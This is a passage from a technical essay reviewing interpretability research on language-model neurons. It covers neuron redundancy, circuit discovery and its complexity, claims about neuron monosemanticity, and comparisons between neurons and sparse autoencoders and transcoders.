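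Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". But neurons whose contributions simply add up can also look redundant when the measure is based on probabilities. Suppose words that begin with a vowel start 4 logits behind words that begin with a consonant, and each of six neurons raises them by 2 logits relative to the consonant words. With all six neurons, the vowel words lead by 8 logits and have a total probability of 99.97%. With five, they lead by 6 and have 99.75%. With none, they have 1.8%. Removing one neuron gives a divergence of about 0.002 and removing all six gives about 4, although every neuron contributes the same number of logits. Measuring the change in logits when one neuron is removed would show its full effect.

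The real neurons are less equal than this, but the same effect may explain part of their apparent redundancy. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had shown truly simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, and that causes whose effects add up are much easier to find. The "an" community is a good candidate, but settling the question would require a test on logits.

Other communities are easier to disrupt. One has seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 and copies names from earlier in the text. For example, it lets the model repeat the file name "Delta" after "Delta.exe" has appeared. Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the community's mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Removing neurons one at a time would have easily identified this one, so a strong effect from one removal is informative even though a weak effect isn't.

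### One prompt in ten

Communities explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the new prompts. A single community explained at least four layers on 8.7% of the prompts and at least twelve on 3.3%. Even with a limit of 16 neurons per community, coverage was 6.7%.

Some of this is chance, because among thousands of communities, a few will pass on almost any kind of prompt. In a smaller run, the researchers swapped neurons between communities while keeping each community's size and layers the same. The shuffled communities covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones.

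Most of the communities perform simple functions. The researchers had a language model sort 5,281 of them by function. Of these, 42% completed common phrases, such as "each other", and another 20% suppressed particular words. The 3% that handled grammar covered 15% of the prompts that the sorted communities explained. Another 4% handled retrieval and computation, including arithmetic and copying. Shilov and colleagues suggest that training may dedicate small groups of neurons to frequent tasks that need precise answers, but they point out that frequent tasks are also easier for the method to find.

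For the other 90% of prompts, the model may spread the computation over far more than 128 neurons, but the method could also have missed small groups. It analyzes only the final token, so it can't find neurons that work together across several positions. For each value of γ, it also assigns each neuron to just one community, even if the neuron has several functions.

Redundancy can hide groups from this method too. If two communities can each produce the right word, removing either one changes little, so neither passes the necessity test. The same happens when later layers compensate for the removal. The tests can reveal redundancy between members of one community, but not between two communities unless the algorithm puts them in the same group. Small groups could therefore explain more than the 10.3%, and that figure isn't evidence that the remaining predictions depend on large groups.

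### Why not test every group?

Testing every group of neurons would avoid having to guess which ones belong together, but there are far too many groups. The 86,016 neurons in the six layers of the "an" community form about 3.7 billion pairs. At a thousand tests per second, checking every pair on a single prompt would take 43 days. The same neurons form about 5.6 × 10²⁶ sets of six, and checking them all at that rate would take over a million times the age of the universe.

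Testing only pairs would probably miss this community. Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 together gave a divergence of 0.65, just below the threshold of 0.7, even with nearly all the other neurons in the six layers already at zero.

A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to solve the problem in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that, for networks made only of MLP layers, it is NP-complete to decide whether removing some set of at most *u* neurons would change the output on a given input. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Finding a small set that is sufficient by itself is just as hard, and even approximating the answers is intractable in general. These results concern the worst case, so trained networks could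 be easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

They also show that an analyst can efficiently achieve a more modest goal, which is to find a set of neurons that reproduces the output and one neuron in that set whose removal breaks it. A simple way is to remove neurons in sequence until the output changes. In the redundancy example, removing *n*₁ and then *n*₂ changes nothing, so *n*₃ is sufficient by itself, and removing it breaks the output. In a different order, the same procedure would find *n*₁ or *n*₂. Each answer is correct, but it does not show that the other two neurons could do the same job.

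*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to find the smallest sufficient set without trying every candidate. The method uses blocking sets, which are groups of neurons that cannot all be left out if the output is to be reproduced reliably. Any sufficient set must therefore include at least one neuron from each blocking set. In the redundancy example, the three neurons together form a blocking set, so one of them is enough. In the joint need example, each neuron is a blocking set by itself, so both are necessary. Choosing the fewest neurons that include one from every blocking set is also NP-complete, but the paper reports that this approach is much faster than checking every subset and sometimes finds the exact answer.

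Adolfi and colleagues prove that testing every combination of neurons is feasible when the list of candidates is small, and Shilov and colleagues needed only 64 tests per prompt for the "an" community. But the number of combinations doubles with each extra neuron, so a community of 128 neurons, the largest they allowed, would need 3.4 × 10³⁸ tests per prompt.

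## Are the neurons of current language models readable after all?

An analyst who already knew what each neuron did could choose which ones to test together instead of searching through combinations. In 2023 there seemed to be little hope of knowing this. Anthropic wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Cammarata recalls how low the scores for neurons were. *Towards Monosemanticity* rated neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata also started an OpenAI project that had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. It found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

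New work in 2026 revived the case for neurons. In January, Arora and colleagues showed that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as learned features do. Cammarata's essay and a companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, both from the interpretability company Goodfire, came out in the autumn, followed by a study by Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic. The 2026 figures come from different models and tests than the 2023 figures, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to better tools and how much to newer models. The one-layer model may also have been an unusually hard case, because Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found the most mixing in the first quarter of a model's MLP layers, and a one-layer model has no later layers.

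### One main job for each pole

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Qwen3-32B is a dense model, which runs every neuron on every token. Cammarata reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each token. One of these is Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters.

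The essay describes these audits as preliminary. Cammarata cut the overall score from a draft, then restored it because early reviewers felt unanchored without even a rough number. The share of poles that represent one thing depends on the layer, on what counts as one thing, and most of all on how weak an activation the analyst still counts. One neuron in the essay activates strongly for the *Titanic* and more weakly for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from relatively small samples that about 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures.

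The type of cutoff matters as well as its level. Suppose that for every 10,000 tokens, a neuron outputs 10 on one token about the *Titanic*, 4 on 19 tokens about other voyages, and almost nothing on the rest. An analyst who keeps activations of at least half the maximum will see only the *Titanic* tokens, while one who keeps the top 0.1% of tokens will see nine about other voyages for every one about the *Titanic*. Cammarata prefers cutoffs based on a neuron's own range of activations. In cases like this one, such cutoffs tend to make neurons look more specialised.

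Whether two things are related is also a judgement. A tool reported that the *Titanic* neuron had some unrelated functions, but in many of these cases the next word was "boat". The tool missed the connection because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata says apparent exceptions almost always turn out to be related. That may be true, but if analysts examine the exceptions more closely than the neurons that already seem clean, their corrections can only raise the score. They could check for this by mixing the top passages of two randomly chosen neurons and counting how often a judge finds a single function for the mixture.

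The most famous polysemantic neuron has also been reinterpreted. *Zoom In* reported no shared property that could explain why this InceptionV1 neuron responded to both cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata now says that it was responding to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. If so, the neuron should also respond to V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car, which doesn't follow from the original explanation.

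Counting poles instead of neurons also affects the result. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, 81% of neurons have one job at each pole, and those two jobs may be unrelated. Counting this way is reasonable because the two poles can be quite separate detectors, but it means a "clean" neuron can have two meanings. Liu and colleagues, who consider polysemanticity widespread, counted two or three concepts per neuron in Qwen3-4B. Someone who separated the poles and treated offshoots as part of the main job might describe many of the same neurons as clean.

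Even a small unexplained share amounts to many neurons. If 2–4% of the poles in Qwen3-8B were not understood, that would be about 18,000 to 35,000 poles.

### Keeping only the strongest activations

Tigges and colleagues supplement the essay with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose MLP blocks consist of many small blocks called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token, and one shared expert runs on every token.

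Neurons could have proved unusable for analysis in three ways. Individual neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to too many different things to describe briefly, or no description might be precise enough to predict when they fire.

For the first, they ranked the neurons in the chosen experts by activation strength on each token and set the weakest 92.2% to zero. That left 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer, with a different 320 on each token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

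Loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the loss was originally 2, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058, which would result if each of these probabilities fell by about 6%. The average would rise by the same amount if the probability fell by a factor of 330 for one token in 100 and didn't change for the rest. A small rise in average loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the weak activations are unimportant for every token.

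A network can rely on a small share of its neurons at any moment even when each neuron has many meanings. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense block of 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse one. Roughly 160 of the dense neurons should account for most of the activity on a typical token, 20 for each of the eight sparse neurons active at a time. Yet each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones.

Tigges and colleagues traced the circuits around each neuron to find out what the important activations do. They looked at which earlier neurons made it fire and how later neurons used its output, then grouped similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one mode with far more causal effect than the others. For example, one neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for "Tornado". They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

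Circuits are a better basis than topics for distinguishing a neuron's modes, because the model may process two passages in the same way even if they seem unrelated to a person. But weighting modes by their effect on ordinary text makes rare ones look unimportant. A neuron can count as having one dominant mode even if it has another that matters in only one passage in a million.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

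AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways.

In the detection test, a language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. These descriptions did much better than the GPT-2 XL ones that Huang and colleagues tested, but random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron fires only on "Denver" and its description is "cities in Colorado", the judge will make few mistakes on random passages, because hardly any of them mention Boulder or Aspen.

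The figure also depends on how often the neuron fires in the test. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge correctly labels 95% of the passages where the neuron fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge correctly picks out 95 and wrongly picks out 4,995, so the neuron fires in about one in 54 of the passages selected.

The researchers ablated a neuron and measured the damage. They then simulated the neuron by having a model predict its activation on each token from its description, and used these predictions in place of the real activations. This reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed. For example, if ablation raises the loss on some passages from 2.00 to 2.10, and the best possible result is 2.02, reversing 73% would lower the loss to about 2.04.

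This is stronger evidence than a correlation between predicted and real activations, because it weights errors by how much they affect the model. However, it covers only passages with high activations, and it tests one neuron at a time while every other neuron keeps its real activation. When several neurons do the same job, ablating one may do almost no damage, so there is little to recover.

Models used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons, but not that they are complete. If a neuron responds strongly to chess and less strongly to tax, a description that mentions only chess can still be enough to write text that activates it more strongly than anything in the corpus.

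The descriptions are most precise for a neuron's strongest activations, those above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which also account for most of its influence on the rest of the model. Kopf and colleagues likewise found that descriptions got worse at lower activations. The two Goodfire publications add that the activations that are hardest to describe also matter least to the model, at least on average.

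### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap studied what each neuron contributes to the output, because a neuron may fire in many different contexts but can only move the residual stream forwards or backwards along one line. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

They read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts that a model is about to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which one set of numbers changes when another set does. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many positions in a body of text to get one fixed linear map for each layer. This map turns a vector in the residual stream into a list of words that the vector makes more likely.

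The "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why this helps. It contributes "John" when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when the prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts are otherwise unrelated, so the neuron looks polysemantic to someone who studies what makes it fire. An existing automated description of when it fires doesn't mention "John". But its contribution, which comes only from its negative pole, is the same in both cases.

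Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The figure covers only concepts added at the same time, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of input. A neuron could also add one concept through its positive pole and an unrelated one through its negative pole. The figure leaves open what counts as a concept. The word "John" can refer to the author of a Gospel or to a piece of software, and other parts of the model have to keep track of which one the text is about.

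The figure also depends on the lens. If a vector makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the average is zero and the lens misses the effect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, point out that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, mostly discards the ones that give poor results, and filters out spurious words. Errors in the original lens could make the 1% figure too high or too low, since noise can add an unrelated word to a neuron's list or hide a real one.

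Another reason to doubt that neurons are readable was that each layer might represent the same concept differently, which would make a label learned in one layer useless in another. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes sense because layers add to a shared residual stream. A vector that an early neuron adds will still be there many layers later unless something cancels it, and it's simpler if later neurons can all read it the same way.

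Shone and Dunlap also studied how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, as expected from the redundancy found in ablation experiments. But the neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. To complete "The Eiffel Tower is in", for example, a model might combine neurons for France, famous landmarks and capital cities, all of which favour "Paris". Each neuron could have a clear label even though none of them stores the fact.

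A fact like the Eiffel Tower's location is hard to remove from a model even when the neurons involved have clear labels. An analyst would have to change many neurons, and most of them would have other uses. The neuron for France, for example, also helps with French food, French history and other French cities.

### More neurons for every token

All the sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues came from one model. inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense and six mixture-of-experts. For each model, they found how few of the most strongly activated neurons they could keep on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

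In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The total number of neurons grew 36-fold, however, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in all four dense families:

| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
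| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The dense models also needed a much larger share of their neurons than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept, partly because Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched and didn't count it. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept was about 18%. (This matches a shared expert with 512 neurons, since 320 + 512 is 18% of 4,096 + 512.) When they ranked all the active neurons together, including those in the shared expert, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit.

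These results make it harder to explain a whole prediction, but they don't refute Cammarata's claim about individual neurons. A larger model may use more neurons because it detects more features of the text, and each neuron could still detect just one feature. The comparison is also slightly unfair to large models because they usually start with a lower loss, which makes the allowed 2.9% rise smaller in absolute terms. For example, the limit is 0.087 for a starting loss of 3 but 0.058 for a starting loss of 2. And since the method keeps the neurons with the strongest activations, which aren't always the most useful, a better choice of neurons might need fewer.

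Still, the numbers are large enough to matter in practice. Reading the descriptions of the 286,000 neurons active on one token, at five seconds each, would take more than 16 days without a break. Each of those neurons is active through one of its two poles. If Cammarata's percentages also held for the poles in use on that token, between 5,700 and 11,400 of the neurons would be active through a pole that nobody understands.

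Dravid and colleagues found a similar pattern when they matched neurons across separately trained models. Larger models had more matching neurons, but these made up a smaller share of the total. At an exponent of 0.6, the middle of their range, a 36-fold increase in neurons would produce about 8.6 times as many matches. In Gemma 3, the same increase multiplied the number of neurons needed per token by 20.5. The two results come from different models, and a neuron can be readable without having a match elsewhere. But if both trends hold generally, the most recognisable neurons will make up a shrinking share of those a model uses to predict each token.

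Another objection from inneratom-ai applies only to mixture-of-experts models. The neurons in their experts look unusually selective, because each neuron's strongest activations fall on only a few different tokens. This selectivity may come from the router, since an expert's neurons run only on the tokens the router sends to that expert. If the router sent an expert only full stops, commas and question marks, even a neuron with random weights would look like a punctuation detector.

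To test how much the router's sorting of tokens matters, inneratom-ai took two mixture-of-experts models and regrouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar items. The neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router's groups, which suggests that much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the result may not apply there.

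The router's sorting is part of how these models work, so it is correct to say that a neuron that runs only on punctuation carries information only about punctuation. But the router is partly responsible for that selectivity. The objection therefore limits what we can conclude about dense models from the Goodfire experiments. It doesn't affect the audit of Qwen3-32B, which has no router. To test the 90% figure, inneratom-ai plan a separate labelling study.

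### Rare text and unusual prompts

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, accepts much of the Goodfire work but questions whether it covers the right text. One reason for studying the inside of a model is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody has tried. A theory that explains ordinary text may be of little help there, so testingthewaters asks which prompts and documents the researchers used, and suggests several other kinds:

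- patterns that the model can only learn from the prompt, such as observations from a randomly generated environment whose next observation it must predict
- random strings of words, and "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers give special emphasis in training
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

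The first kind would be a particularly good test of neuron descriptions. If the rule exists only in the prompt, no neuron can have learned it beforehand, so the model has to compute the answer using more general neurons. Their descriptions might not explain much about how it does so.

The existing tests give limited reassurance about any of these. A description can predict a neuron's activity on random web text and fail on jailbreaks, just as the descriptions in the BERT study changed from one dataset to another. Average loss is even less sensitive to rare failures. If ablation raised the loss by 10 on one token in a million, enough to ruin that prediction, the average would rise by only 0.00001.

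The synthesis test goes beyond the corpus, because the new texts produced stronger activations than any existing passage. But the models wrote those texts from the descriptions, so the texts covered only meanings that the analysts already knew. The stronger activations also show that a corpus of ten billion tokens doesn't reveal how strongly a neuron can fire, which is a reason to worry about deliberately unusual prompts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests neurons on models with planted behaviours, which is closer to what testingthewaters has in mind.

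### Named neurons and explained behaviour

New evidence from separate methods, which examine what makes neurons fire, the circuits around them, and what they add, all suggests that most neurons in language models have a small number of functions that a person can name. The exact share remains uncertain, and the evidence is much better for strong activations on ordinary text than for anything else.

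*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports differing views among other researchers on how much this matters. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

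Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, so there are about 95 billion pairs in which an earlier neuron can affect a later one directly through the residual stream. Naming every neuron would make these connections easier to read, but someone would still have to work out which connections matter on a given prompt and what they do together. The names also don't cover the attention blocks.

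Predicting behaviour is a more demanding test than naming neurons. Shilov and colleagues found nine neurons in the first seven layers of Llama-3.1-8B that detect the plural ending "-s". After "Finally, some NGOs", the model's top prediction is "are". When the researchers removed the nine neurons, the top prediction became "leaders", as if "NGO" were singular and described the leaders. The group's function explains this specific change in the model's output. The researchers' communities of neurons met this sort of standard, for at least one layer, on only about one prompt in ten.

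In small models built for the purpose, neurons that can be named can also explain predictions. In the sparse model that Korznikov and colleagues trained on children's stories, small circuits of readable neurons reproduce individual predictions, and one of them has only 11 neurons. An equivalent test for a large model would replace all the neurons that a prediction depends on with simulations based on their descriptions, then check whether the model still makes the same prediction. Recovering 73% of the damage from one missing neuron is little evidence of how this test would turn out, because the errors of thousands of simulated neurons could add up or cancel out.

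testingthewaters proposes a simpler standard, which is whether an explanation tells us more about what the model will do than the prompt does. A neuron labelled "chess" that fires on a passage about chess fails this test, however accurate the label. Even the "John" neuron adds little for someone who already knows who wrote the fourth Gospel. A readable neuron is most useful when it reveals something that the prompt doesn't, such as a suspicion that the user is lying or a hidden instruction that the model is about to follow.

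## Do learned features do better than neurons?

The main alternative to analyzing neurons is to learn a dictionary of directions and analyze those instead. Each direction can combine any number of neurons, so a dictionary can have separate directions for French and code even if every neuron responds to both. It can also have many more directions than the layer has neurons, which it would need if the layer stores features in superposition.

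### Rebuilding activations from a few items

A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's activation vector *x* into a longer list of feature activations, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from the list:

*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x*′ = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

The first step is the encoder, which decides how active each feature is. The second is the decoder, in which each *d*ᵢ is the direction of one feature, with a length of 1, and *b* and *c* are learned constants. Training minimises

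|*x* − *x*′|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The two neurons that output *F* + *C* and *F* − *C* for French and code show how this can undo entanglement. On purely French text, their activations are (1, 1). A dictionary with one item for each sign of each neuron needs two items, each with a value of 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary with an item along (1, 1)/√2 needs only that item, with a value of 1.41. An item along (1, −1)/√2 reduces the total for code in the same way. Both dictionaries rebuild these activations perfectly, but the one that separates French from code has a lower penalty. With that dictionary, an analyst can remove French from a mixed text, whose activations are (2, 0), and get (1, −1), the pattern for code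 alone.

However, the penalty favors short descriptions, whether or not they match what the network uses. On the mixed text, the French and code items add up to 2.83, while the first neuron alone comes to 2. If more than about 41% of the texts that contain French or code contain both, the neurons have a lower overall penalty than the French and code items. A larger dictionary can get a lower penalty than either by adding a third item for "French with code", even if the network has no such feature.

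The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If the true value of a feature is *a*, the value that minimises (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f* is *a* − λ/2. Many newer dictionaries therefore limit the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps only the *k* largest features on each token, and JumpReLU sets any feature below a learned threshold to zero.

A transcoder has the same structure but a different target. It reads the input of an MLP block and tries to predict the block's output:

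|MLP(*x*) − *y*′|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

A sparse autoencoder describes the neurons' activations in terms of learned features, while a transcoder uses different units to approximate the neurons' output from their input. If the approximation is good, an analyst can trace a computation from one feature to the next without interpreting the mixed neurons. Both methods leave some error, and the features don't show what the network does with the part they miss.

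### The result that launched the programme

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on eight billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train models whose neurons each respond to a single feature, by letting very few neurons fire at a time. A small example shows why this failed. Suppose text contains one of four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next word, and the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires for one feature, the model can predict the word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability among three words, so the average loss is 0.75 × log 3, or about 0.82. If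 the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is only log 2, or about 0.69. Training to predict text therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues argue that a dictionary trained on squared error does not necessarily have this problem.

One of the researchers rated neurons and features for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. The rater saw examples from the whole range of activations, so the features' scores don't reflect only their strongest activations.

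One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was highly active. The feature's direction gave substantial weight to 27 neurons, and the neuron that correlated with it most responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone who studied only neurons would have missed the feature. The researchers also retrained the language model from a different random start, trained a new dictionary on it, and found a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original.

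When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the 4,096-feature dictionary's reconstruction of them, the model kept 79% of the MLP block's benefit to its predictions. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%.

### How much overlap remains?

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how well dictionaries separate concepts in newer models. For each of four parts of speech, the study listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. In Gemma-2-2B, about 38% of the units on these lists appeared on all four. The overlap was about 18% in a dictionary of about 16,000 features and lower in one of about 65,000.

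This measure may exaggerate the mixing, because a feature that fires strongly on almost every word would be on all four lists. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also compared each unit's distribution of activations across the four parts of speech, with a score that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. The average was 0.34 for the original model, 0.54 for the smaller dictionary and 0.60 for the larger one. The dictionaries clearly reduced the overlap, but a lot remained.

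The remaining overlap matters when someone tries to remove a concept. The researchers compared removal in the dictionary with removal in the original model 40 times, and counted removal as better where it damaged the target concept more relative to other concepts. Setting whole units to zero worked better in the dictionary in only 19 of the 40 cases. A gentler method, which reduces each activation in proportion to the probability that it came from the target concept, worked better in the dictionary in 38. For example, if an activation of 5 has a 75% chance of coming from a noun, removing nouns cuts it to 1.25.

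The original units in this study were coordinates of the model's hidden state, which are a weak baseline because they have no nonlinearity of their own. The study doesn't show whether dictionaries separate concepts better than MLP neurons do.

### A fairer test for neurons

The choice of baseline had also made neurons look worse in research on circuits, which are small sets of units that produce a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues compared circuits of neurons with circuits of dictionary features in Llama 3.1 8B, using the task of matching verbs to subjects. They scored each circuit on two measures:

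- Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that remains when every unit outside the circuit is set to its average. Ideally it is 1.
- Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit itself is set to its average. Ideally it is 0, despite the name.

Suppose the model gives the right verb a logit 4 higher than the wrong verb's, and this gap falls to zero when every unit is set to its average. If the circuit alone produces a gap of 3.6 and the remaining units alone produce a gap of 0.2, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05.

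About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Circuits made of these neurons were as small and faithful as those made of dictionary features. Earlier comparisons had found that neurons did much worse, for two reasons.

First, they had used the coordinates of the MLP block's output instead of the neurons' activations. Each of this model's 4,096 output coordinates is a weighted sum of all 14,336 neurons in the block. If a single neuron matters, a circuit of neurons needs only that neuron, but a circuit of output coordinates may need thousands of coordinates, because the neuron's output vector is nonzero in nearly all of them. Switching to activations made the circuits a hundred times smaller, which closed much of the gap.

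The rest of the gap came from the attribution method. Most researchers used integrated gradients, which moves an activation in steps from its value on one sentence ("The parent") to its value on another ("The parents") and averages the gradients at those steps. This is slow, and often noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which needs only one backward pass. It treats some of the nonlinear parts as constants and splits the credit when two numbers are multiplied. For example, a gated neuron that multiplies 2.86 by 2 outputs about 5.7. Multiplying each factor by its gradient credits each with 5.7, for a total of 11.4. RelP halves each share so that the total matches the neuron's output.

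The researchers then asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high attribution and picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital, and matched the groups that earlier research had used transcoders to find in another model. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. But changing the group for "state" did not alter the top answer, so a group with a meaningful description did not always have a visible effect on the output.

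These experiments show that a dictionary isn't necessary for finding small circuits on some tasks, but the circuits may be hard to understand. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Neurons in disguise

Circuits of neurons and circuits of transcoder features may look alike because many of their units are the same. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if it reads from and writes to nearly the same directions as a single neuron. In most of their analyses, they require a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder.

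In 13 publicly available transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features accounted for 38–83% of all feature activations two thirds of the way through the model. In Gemma 3 4B, they made up only 9% of the dictionary at that depth but 64% of the activations, because they fire much more often than other features. When averaged over the second half of each model with the stricter threshold of 0.7, their share of activations ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded half in only seven of the 13 transcoders.

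Shabalin and Piotrowski tested which features are stable by training pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed. All were for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units if each sign counts separately. With the TopK design, only about 22,000 features in a dictionary of about a million recurred in the other transcoder, and nearly half of those were neuron features. In smaller dictionaries, most recurring features were neuron features. The other recurring features had often barely moved from their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity to them of 0.48, compared with about zero for neuron features.

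JumpReLU transcoders gave a different result. One with 262,000 features had about 67,000 that recurred, but only about 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurring features did not correspond to a single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these. Most of the public transcoders they examined use JumpReLU, so we should not dismiss all features other than neuron features as accidents of training.

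In another experiment, the researchers started TopK training from the neurons' own directions. The transcoders reached the same loss faster, but the share of features whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Two dictionaries can therefore fit a layer equally well and still divide it into different features, so low reconstruction error does not show that either one has found the units the network uses.

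Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked whether the transcoders respond to small input changes as the original MLP block does. They compared the two Jacobians using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. In layer 22, a whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did its neuron features alone, while all its other features together scored about 0.05. The neuron features therefore behave more like the block than the other features do, but the match is still loose.

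### Good predictions, good reconstructions and rare phrases

A replacement for an MLP block can copy the block's output closely without preserving the model's predictions, and vice versa. Suppose the block outputs (1, 3) and only the first number affects the next word. Approximating the output as (1, 0) gives a squared error of 9 but doesn't change the prediction, while (0.5, 3) gives a squared error of only 0.25 but does change it.

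Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with pruned layers that kept only the most active neurons, usually between 32 and 128 per token. On Gemma 3 4B, pruning alone left the output further from the original than a constant guess at the average would have been. After they trained a linear correction to each layer's output, the pruned neurons preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, although the transcoders still reconstructed the outputs better. The pattern held in other models.

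The correction is small, with about 6.6 million weights per layer in Gemma 3 4B, compared with 1.3 billion for a transcoder with 262,144 features. But the researchers trained it partly to reduce KL divergence, which they also used for the comparison, so the neurons had an advantage. One family of transcoders did better than neurons at practical circuit sizes on a measure of how completely a traced circuit accounts for a prediction.

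In a test of interpretability, a language model was given ten passages for each of two units and had to decide which unit an extra passage belonged to. It did about as well for neurons as for transcoder features when all the passages came from the top of the activation range, but noticeably worse for neurons when they came from the whole range. This fits Tigges and colleagues' finding that neuron descriptions are most precise for strong activations.

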